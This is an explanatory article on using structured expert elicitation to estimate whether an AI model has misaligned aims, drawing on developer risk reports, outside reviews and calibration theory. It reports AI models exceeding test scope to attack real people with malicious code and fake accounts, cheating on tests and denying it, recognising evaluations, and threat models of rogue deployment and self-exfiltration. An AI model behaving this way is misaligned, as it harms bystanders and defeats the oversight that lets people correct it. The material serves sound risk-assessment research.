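# Structured Expert Elicitation for Judging Whether an AI Model Has Misaligned Aims

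## What the panel is asked to judge, and the ideas needed to follow it

Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for obtaining probabilities from experts about things nobody can measure. The organisers fix a precise question, choose a panel, collect each member's estimate separately and combine the estimates by a rule stated in advance. Scientists and regulators have used them to assess reactor accidents, volcanic eruptions and the sources of food poisoning. A newer use is to judge whether a particular AI model has misaligned aims, meaning goals that steer its behaviour across situations and that its developers did not intend.

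### What misaligned aims are, and why nobody can see them

Developers train a language model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model predicts text well, then adjusting them further until its answers and actions score well with human or automatic graders. They do not write goals into the model directly. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that this leaves developers without a complete blueprint of the system's internal logic. Training might produce a model that aims to help its users, or one that aims for high scores from whatever is grading it. The two behave alike as long as helping users earns the high scores.

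The words "across situations" in the definition help distinguish an aim from a mistake. A model that deletes the wrong file because it misread an instruction has made a mistake, whereas one that deletes logs whenever they would reveal a shortcut, in coding, bookkeeping and research, is behaving as if it had an aim. Some patterns fall in between because they appear only under particular conditions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly treats "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment as separate risks. How far today's models have lasting aims is in dispute. Models have resorted to blackmail and sabotage in experiments, but CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, calls it unproven that models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control an enduring goal.

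Scheming means having misaligned aims and hiding them on purpose, for example by behaving well when tested, so not every model with misaligned aims is scheming. Researchers define scheming differently. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, count any covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or deployers intend. The annotation guide in *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, also requires a long-term goal of self-protection or of gaining power. A model that secretly rigs its own test results to get a good grade would count as scheming under the first definition but probably not under the second, so two experts could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is scheming.

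Observers have to infer an AI model's aims from its behaviour. This kind of inference is fairly safe with animals because we know roughly what they want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) lists feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. A biologist who knows which drive is at work can infer what an animal believes from what it does. With a language model, both the drives and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Good behaviour is also weak evidence of good aims, because a capable system with unintended aims may behave well when doing so serves them. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls behavioural success an increasingly weak signal of alignment.

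### Three kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence comes from behaviour in tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. It had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode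 in simulation to test whether a belief that these people weren't real explained the attack. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. With about four additions, the model more often than not answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

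What a model says about itself is a second source, and an attractive one because asking takes little effort. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested such statements by comparing models' predictions of their own behaviour with how often the behaviour actually occurred. On its measure of predictive fit, a model's answers about itself scored 0.24, while the answers other models gave about themselves predicted that same model better, at 0.35. The models seem to draw on general knowledge of how AI systems behave, and naming the model itself as the subject mostly made the answers more flattering. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) raises the further possibility that models trained to be helpful may report whatever they take the user to prefer. Models may also deny what they have done. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported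 that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from inside the model. Interpretability researchers record the numbers that pass through a network as it works and try to identify which patterns correspond to which concepts. Anthropic applied such tools to Mythos 5.2, a successor of Mythos 5, to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected this state to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or above, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, the document published with the model, as reported by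 cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post objects that the card barely estimates how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. More basically, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that inferring goals from internal states depends on what those states mean, and that both internal and behavioural measures presuppose a list of possible goals to look for.

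### Why the evidence does not add up to a probability

None of these three figures (nine runs in 43, a predictive fit of 0.24, and 43% of transcripts) is the probability that a model has misaligned aims, and that probability can't be calculated from them alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, describes combining test results, incident records and expert judgment in a principled way as an open problem for AI risk generally.

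Probability theory does supply a rule for learning from evidence. Write M for "the model has misaligned aims" and E for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

odds of M after seeing E = odds of M before × [probability of E if M is true ÷ probability of E if M is false]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an expert starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then reads about the attack on the maintainer. The expert thinks a model with misaligned aims would do this with probability 60%, and a model without them with probability 20%. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25%. A colleague also starts at 10% but thinks any model trained hard on hacking tasks might do this, whether or not its aims are misaligned. The colleague keeps the 60% but replaces the 20% with 50%, so the ratio is 1.2 and the probability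 rises only to about 12%.

Neither expert can look up the figures, because measuring them would take a large collection of models known to have misaligned aims and another known to lack them. No such collection exists, apart from some models that researchers have deliberately built with flaws. The AISI investigation is consistent with both readings. Järviniemi and colleagues found support for what they call motivated reasoning, in which the model wrongly concludes that its approach to the task is acceptable. They also suggested that Mythos 5's training may carry over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. They noted that deciding whether it does would require detailed information about the training process.

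Clean results are no easier to interpret. In the same simulations, Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the investigators thought part of the improvement might come from the model's greater awareness that it could be in an alignment test. If a model with misaligned aims would also have passed, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result should hardly change anyone's view of the model's aims.

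Experts can also double count evidence. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27 and would take an expert from 10% to 75%. If all three are symptoms of one underlying quirk, the first takes the expert to 25% and the other two add nothing. Someone has to judge which case is closer to the truth. Each of these steps requires judgment, which can either be left implicit or be written down where others can check it.

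### Degrees of belief and calibration

A 25% chance that a model has misaligned aims is a degree of belief, which measures how strongly the available evidence leads a person to expect one answer over the other. The chance of rolling a six describes what happens over many rolls, but there is no comparable series for a model whose training is finished and which either has misaligned aims or does not. In terms of a bet, someone whose degree of belief is 25% would regard £25 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the model turns out to have misaligned aims. Touzet and colleagues favour this reading for AI risk because the events are rare and knowledge changes quickly, so long-run frequencies are often unavailable, whereas a degree of belief can change as new evidence arrives.

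Degrees of belief are personal, but they can be checked. Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often the statements turn out to be true. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 80% to each of 50 statements. If 40 of them prove true, the expert is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 do, or 60%, the expert was overconfident. The check needs a fair number of questions. With only ten statements at 80%, a perfectly calibrated expert would still see six or fewer come true about 12% of the time by chance. A well-calibrated person may also know little about the individual statements. Someone who knows only that 30% of the statements on a list are true can answer "30%" to every one and be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which statements are true.

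An expert's calibration cannot be checked on the question of whether a particular model has misaligned aims, because there is only one model and one answer. Even if the answer became known, a stated 25% would be compatible with either outcome. The answer may also never become known, or become known too late. Actuaries can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, and, as Jackson and colleagues observe, waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the estimate. A scheming model would make the answer harder to find by concealing its aims. Organisers can at most measure an expert's calibration on other questions from the same field and assume that it carries over.

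### How expert elicitation developed

The modern procedures go back to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to take the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Nobody could test this by experiment. The experts answered separately over several rounds, with controlled feedback between rounds, and the procedure became known as the Delphi method.

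The next step came in 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. It was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system by breaking the failure into smaller events and giving each a probability. Records were not enough to estimate all of these probabilities, so the study relied partly on experts' assessments, which it documented. Readers could see that the assessments differed widely, but the study offered no tested way to decide which experts to believe.

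Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft in the Netherlands, took up that problem in the 1980s. He proposed treating experts somewhat like measuring instruments, by testing them on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well. An early study by Cooke and two colleagues showed why the choice of questions matters. Experienced experts did much better than inexperienced ones on questions from their own field, but the two groups did about equally well on questions outside it. Scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance in the field.

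### The task in order

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. It differs from what AI researchers call "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show what it can do. Expert elicitation takes time and a skilled facilitator. Jackson and colleagues see its growing use in AI risk work as partly a way of making up for weak tests, with the danger that people will rely on subjective judgment where better tests could reduce the uncertainty.

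Applied to a model's aims, the work runs in this order:

1. **Question.** The organisers write the target question, the one whose true answer is unknown, so that every expert understands it in the same way.
2. **Evidence.** They assemble an evidence file, a common set of test results, transcripts and analyses.
3. **Panel.** They choose the experts and record what each brings, including ties to the developer.
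4. **Rounds.** The experts give separate estimates with reasons, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise.
5. **Scoring.** The experts also answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and the organisers score them on the results.
6. **Pooling.** A stated rule combines the individual probabilities into one.
7. **Correction for common error.** Experts who share training, evidence and assumptions tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove the part of the error they share. The organisers estimate how large that part could be and allow for it in the probability they report.

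## How developers and outside reviewers state the risk today

The main published judgment about a model's aims usually comes from the company that built it. Staff gather the evidence, write an argument and describe the risk in words such as "very low". An outside organisation sometimes reviews the result. Anthropic has published several of these assessments since October 2025, so readers can see how its judgment changed and why.

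The verdicts are about the risk that a model's misaligned actions will contribute to a catastrophe. That risk depends on the model's aims, but also on what it can do and whether anyone would stop it. A model with thoroughly misaligned aims could still get a "very low" rating if it were too weak to do much harm. Judgments about the aims themselves appear as steps in the argument for each verdict.

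### Anthropic's verdicts, 2025 to 2026

The first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, focused on Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not completely negligible". They were less sure about the model's aims, and were "moderately confident" that it had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. The overall rating therefore depended partly on the model's limited ability to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it fell below a preset level.

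In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating, "very low but not negligible", and said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. It gave a number for the size of the harm, using the example of a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but described the chance of such an impact only in words. It called the impact "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing what they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as somewhere in between, since it could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not reliably, and worked both with and without human operators.

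Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered this its best-aligned model so far, but also much more capable than its predecessors and better at working around restrictions. It assessed separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Part of its case that the model had good aims was that earlier models, trained in a similar way, had shown no warning signs in heavy use. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. The rating does not show how much the risk had increased.

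In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in an assessment of Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2. It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Yet according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, kept the new rating, again citing increased uncertainty. In November, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had also rated the risk low for Mythos 5.2. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that model's system card gives the alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment.

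A developer can reasonably raise its risk rating while standing by the argument for the lower one. Suppose the risk is 1% if the argument is sound and 20% if it is flawed, and there is a 10% chance that it is flawed. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 3%, and most of it comes from doubt about the argument. Readers can infer from Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" that it has added some doubt about its argument, but not how much.

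### The August argument, factor by factor

For the August report, Anthropic broke the risk into parts. It separated known misalignment, which it has reason to think exists, from unknown misalignment severe enough to contribute to a catastrophe. It then divided the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each of the three kinds:

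risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The ratings of these factors are all verbal.

| Misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
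| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Anthropic also judged that its list of eight routes to catastrophe was sufficient. The routes include a model copying itself out of the company's control and a model corrupting its successors' training data. Anthropic judged the risk from someone deliberately misaligning a model to be low.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the formula is true by definition, so its usefulness depends on whether anyone can estimate the factors. He also doubts the rating of safeguards as "somewhat likely" to work against pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Detection would already have failed in that case, and the safeguards depend on detection. The probability that safeguards fail has to be estimated assuming the misalignment exists, which would mean that much of what Anthropic believes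 about its monitoring is already wrong.

Anthropic's closest rating to a judgment about aims is that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it. In Anthropic's view, the alignment assessment (tests and audits that look for bad behaviour) and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models makes it "somewhat unlikely", as does an examination of how Anthropic trained these models.

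Whether two ratings of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" combine to "very unlikely" depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each figure is the probability someone starting at 50% would reach from that line of evidence alone. If the four lines are independent, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of about 2%. If they all rest on the same assumption, the combined probability may be no lower than 20%.

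Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims depend on this one. If it is wrong, the absence of warning signs in earlier models and in tests means little. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

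The evidence for the claim is that models do poorly when tested at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise that it is being tested. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice warning signs. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only through a later review.

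### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed most of these assessments. Anthropic provided unredacted drafts, internal documents and interviews with key employees for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with the overall verdict but only "mostly" agreed with two of the supporting claims: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across interactions.

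The main disagreement was about reasoning that a model never writes down. Much of the evidence came from the text a model produces as it works through a problem, and METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely but said the possibility "slightly reduced" its confidence in the conclusion. It also wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. The review process improved the argument, and METR's list of issues fell from 23 in an earlier version of its review to 12 in the final one, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them.

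The wording of METR's own verdict varied. Its summary calls the risk from Opus 4 and its close successor "low", while a later passage calls the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low". Nothing suggests that METR meant to draw a distinction, but Anthropic's August change, ten months later, consisted entirely of moving from one of these ratings to the other.

METR again agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its main worry was that the model might recognise the alignment assessment as a test, which would weaken the results. The same weakness could mislead every expert on a panel at once. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. No one has that evidence when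 deciding whether to release a model. It is also weak evidence against a model that is waiting to act on misaligned aims. Anthropic discussed that possibility in its April update and thought it very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6.

METR's harshest criticism was of a survey used in the February report's section on the risk that AI might automate research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily take over the work of an entry-level researcher. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one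 missing answer as a negative one, which matters when each answer is worth six percentage points. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

The survey covered the model's abilities, not its aims, but it is the closest any of these assessments comes to asking a group of experts for their judgment. Structured elicitation is meant to prevent several of the survey's faults, such as its coarse answer options and the lack of a check on respondents' calibration.

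The terms of review have varied too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more access, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

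METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also relies on the word "plausible". It assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust. Motive is the part that bears on a model's aims, but the conclusion uses one "plausibly" for all three. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agents had a motive and a reader who thinks there is a 60% chance could both accept it.

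### What a verdict in words leaves out

People differ widely in how they read words for likelihood. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but learned that a senior official had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

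Defining a probability term does not ensure that readers will interpret it as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns each of its terms a range, so that "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from the panel's reports and found that their answers departed from these definitions even when they had the definitions in front of them. The ratings in AI risk reports have no such definitions. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and was inclined to rate the August risk "medium" after reading the same arguments. His rating may reflect a real disagreement about the danger or only a different use of the word.

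A verdict in words is also hard to use. If "very unlikely" could mean 1% or 10%, any risk calculated from it is uncertain by a factor of ten, even before counting uncertainty in the other inputs. It is also impossible to check whether the assessors are calibrated, since "low" is compatible with almost any outcome. Vague words can also hide pressure on the reviewer. METR disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgment calls, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions. But if a reviewer did soften a probability from 40% to 15%, using "plausibly" for both would hide a change that numbers would reveal.

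Developers have given some reasons for not stating the risk in numbers. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities for automated research are difficult to assess and that it has no "consensus on a specific likelihood". The same difficulty plainly applies to misalignment, though Anthropic was not writing about it there. Anthropic has also said that ruling out one of its capability thresholds requires assessments "more subjective than we would like", but it describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk".

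These are good reasons to distrust a single precise figure, but weaker reasons to use words instead, because calling a risk "low" is as subjective as calling it 3%. Numbers can also show a lack of consensus. If five assessors privately think 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, readers learn much more from seeing all five figures than from the word "low". The main danger is that readers will mistake a number for a measurement. Publishing the spread of answers and the reasons for them reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

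No well-known published panel has applied the Delphi method or Cooke's method to a particular model's aims, though a private or little-noticed one may exist. The exchanges between Anthropic and METR share some features of these methods, including shared evidence, written reasons and several rounds of revision. But METR's reviewers started from a draft that contained Anthropic's verdict and then recorded whether they agreed with it, whereas a Delphi panel would have required them to write down their own probability first.

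## Writing the question and assembling the evidence

Two expert panels on chemical risks had trouble with the questions they were asked. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports that members of a panel on two flame retardants thought misread questions might have influenced the answers. They had different ideas of what counted as a policy action. They also wanted a box for "I don't know", which they considered very different from "very low confidence". *Policy relevant results from an expert elicitation on the health risks* reports that members of a panel on phthalates found the questions hard to interpret and objected that they could not explain their answers.

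Critics have long complained that ambiguous questionnaires distort the results of expert elicitation. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* follows Cooke in blaming such faults more on improper use than on the method. The question "Is this model misaligned?" is very ambiguous, because experts disagree about what an aim is as well as about whether a given model has one.

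### The clarity test

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear by imagining that they put it to a clairvoyant. In Ronald Howard's version, the clairvoyant knows every event and measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgment. A question passes this clarity test if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will it rain in Delft tomorrow?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether a few drops in one suburb count. It would pass if reworded as "Will the gauge at the Delft weather station collect at least 1 mm of rain tomorrow?"

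A clairvoyant who knew every number in an AI model's network, the whole history of its training and what it would do in any situation still could not say whether the model is "misaligned" until someone decided which of those facts amount to misalignment. The organisers have to make that decision when they word the question.

The people writing the question first specify the model's version and setup, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and the same version can behave differently with different instructions or tools. The question becomes, "Does Model X, as released on 1 October 2026 and run with default settings, internet access and a coding environment, have misaligned aims?"

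Next, the organisers define what counts as an aim. One workable definition is a tendency to bring about a particular outcome even after someone blocks the usual route to it. Suppose a model gets high scores by editing the file that grades its work. If it looks for another way to inflate its score once the file is locked, it has an aim by this definition. If it stops, it may only have had a habit of editing the file. The organisers also need a fixed standard for what the developers intended, such as the description of intended behaviour they had published by the release date. Otherwise each expert has to guess.

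The organisers then replace "across situations" with a threshold. The question now reads:

> Does Model X tend to bring about some outcome that conflicts with the developer's published description of intended behaviour? The question covers the version released on 1 October 2026, run with default settings, internet access and a coding environment. A tendency counts only if the model seeks other routes when someone blocks the usual one, and if it acts this way in at least 1% of the tasks that give it an opportunity, in at least three of these five kinds of work: coding, research, bookkeeping, customer service and computer security.

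The thresholds are arbitrary, and they exclude an aim that appears only under rare conditions. Organisers who worry about such aims should write a second question, because loosening this one would bring back the ambiguity. Words such as "conflicts" and "opportunity" may still cause trouble. A simple test is to give 20 invented cases to two people outside the panel and ask which count as a yes. If one person counts a model that flatters its users everywhere and the other doesn't, the wording needs more work. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* lists repeated testing of this kind among the key issues in elicitation. It also distinguishes topics on which experts have a basis for informed predictions from topics on which nobody does, and careful wording can't supply that basis where it is missing.

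### Questions that nobody may ever settle

The question about Model X passes the clarity test. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, calls for quantities that are observable in principle, and what the model would do across thousands of possible tasks arguably meets that standard. In practice, though, evaluators might never learn the answer if the model behaves well whenever a task looks like a test.

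The organisers can add a discovery that would settle the matter. For example: "By 31 December 2028, will a committee of five outside researchers, with access to the network, its training records and its usage logs, conclude by at least four votes that the answer is yes?" This version will have an answer on a known date, but it asks about the committee's finding, and the two probabilities can be far apart:

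probability of a finding = P(aim) × P(finding if there is an aim) + P(no aim) × P(finding if there is none)

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that Model X has such an aim, a 30% chance that the committee would find the aim if it exists, and a 2% chance that the committee would report one if it doesn't. The expert should then answer the second question with 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 7.6%. A company that published 7.6% as the probability of misaligned aims would understate the expert's 20% estimate by more than half.

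Only the question about the committee can be scored with confidence. If an expert answers 20% to the question about the aim and the committee finds nothing, that does not show that 20% was too high. Scoring the question about the aim only when the truth comes out would bias the scores. Someone may catch a model in an act that proves it has misaligned aims, but it is hard to imagine a discovery that would prove it has none. Over many models, the scored cases would mostly be ones where the answer was yes, so an expert who said 90% every time would score very well. It is better to leave the question about the aim unscored and to test the experts on seed questions.

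### Asking for the whole probability or for its parts

Organisers can ask for the probability of a misaligned aim directly, or split the question into parts and combine the answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure for splitting and combining risk estimates that was developed at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. For cyberattacks, they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

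SaferAI's workshop experience supports splitting a question into narrower ones. Experts said the narrower questions were easier to reason about, and the organisers found it easier to reach agreement on them. Splitting also shows which part of the estimate is most uncertain, and so where another test would help most. However, the experiments usually cited in favour of splitting date from 1988 to 1996, and SaferAI's researchers accept that the results may not carry over to their kind of model.

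Agreement on the parts can also be misleading. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the overall risk, they presumably disagree about how the parts fit together. An overall risk calculated from their narrow answers won't show this disagreement, because the organisers chose how to combine those answers.

Splitting is harder with aims than with cyberattacks. An attack happens in sequential stages, and security specialists have a standard catalogue of them. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for loss of control over AI. Murray and colleagues designed their method to extend to that risk, but SaferAI has since taken a more qualitative approach to it.

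Suppose a panel nevertheless splits the question about Model X into three. It estimates a 70% chance that the model has any stable aims, a 30% chance that at least one is unintended if it has some, and a 50% chance that an unintended aim operates widely enough if there is one. Multiplying these gives 10.5%. If each estimate is a fifth too low, the result is about half of what it should be. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the combined error is largest when an expert errs in the same direction on every part.

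A panel can also underestimate a risk by overlooking one of the ways it could arise. Suppose the panel lists three ways training could have produced a misaligned aim, gives each a probability of 3%, and arrives at a total of about 9%. If there is a fourth way, with a probability of 10%, the total should have been about twice as high. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that, because of such omissions, many current risk models give only lower bounds, which are useful for comparing safety measures but less useful for showing that a risk is below a limit.

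The parts may also depend on one another. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests undetected. If the tests are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of passing all three. But a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others. If passing one test raises the chance of passing each later test to 90%, the chance of passing all three is 16%, or 20 times as high. Organisers can avoid wrongly assuming independence by asking how likely each part is if the earlier ones hold, but the work grows quickly with the number of parts. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities have ten pairwise correlations, while ten quantities have 45.

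### How confidence falls through an argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how confident one would have to be in the parts of an argument to be confident in its conclusion. They used a fragment of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The fragment's conclusion is that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. It has seven components: three claims about how fast the developer would act, three assumptions that each link one claim to its evidence, and an assumption that the three claims together are sufficient.

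If the seven components are independent and each has probability p, the probability that all of them hold is p⁷. For this to equal 95%, p must be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues also used a more cautious rule, which subtracts the doubt about every component from 100%. Under this rule, 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, and p is again about 99.3%. The two rules give more different results when the probabilities are lower. In an illustration where the three claims had probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and the assumptions were also uncertain, multiplication gave 20% and the cautious rule gave zero.

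Barrett and colleagues say both rules assume that the components are independent, but the cautious rule does not need this assumption, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. Dependence between the components matters a great deal when confidence in each is moderate. With seven components at 90% each, the cautious rule gives an overall confidence of 30% and multiplication gives 48%. If the seven either all hold or all fail together, the overall confidence is 90%.

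Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying probabilities also penalises thoroughness, because each uncertain claim added to an argument lowers the result. A more detailed argument that a model is safe therefore makes safety look less likely, and the same happens with an argument that a model is dangerous. For example, if a story about how a misaligned aim arose has ten steps, each with a probability of 80%, the story as a whole gets a probability of about 11%. Organisers can therefore push the answer either way by choosing which claim to break down and how finely.

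A sensible compromise is to ask experts for the overall probability before showing them the organisers' breakdown, and then ask for the probability of each part. An expert whose overall estimate is 25% but whose parts multiply to 5% has to work out which is wrong. The expert's reasons for the revision are probably more useful to readers than either number.

### Asking what each piece of evidence is worth

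Another approach is to ask each expert for a starting probability and a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, then calculate the final figure with Bayes' rule. Two experts who finish at 25% and 5% can then see whether they started with different probabilities or interpreted the same transcript differently.

The most developed example is *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), which tried to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, meaning that they have subjective experiences. Consciousness is just as hard to observe as misaligned aims. The research organisation Rethink Priorities led the project, which began with 206 indicators, such as whether a system keeps an internal representation of itself. Sixteen experts gave probabilities that the indicators were present in language models from 2024, though ten of them answered only part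 of the survey. The indicators bear on 20 broader features, including attention and intelligence. How much each feature matters depends on which of 13 views of consciousness, or "stances", one adopts.

The researchers, not the experts, set the likelihood ratios, based on the literature and consultations with specialists. They assigned a ratio to each verbal grade, with "strong support" initially set at 8 to 1. They gave every system the same starting probability of one in six and averaged the results across the stances.

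| System | Combined likelihood ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28 | 85% |
| Chickens | 4.6 | 47% |
| Language models from 2024 | 0.43 | 8% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with fixed scripts | 0.05 | 0.6% |

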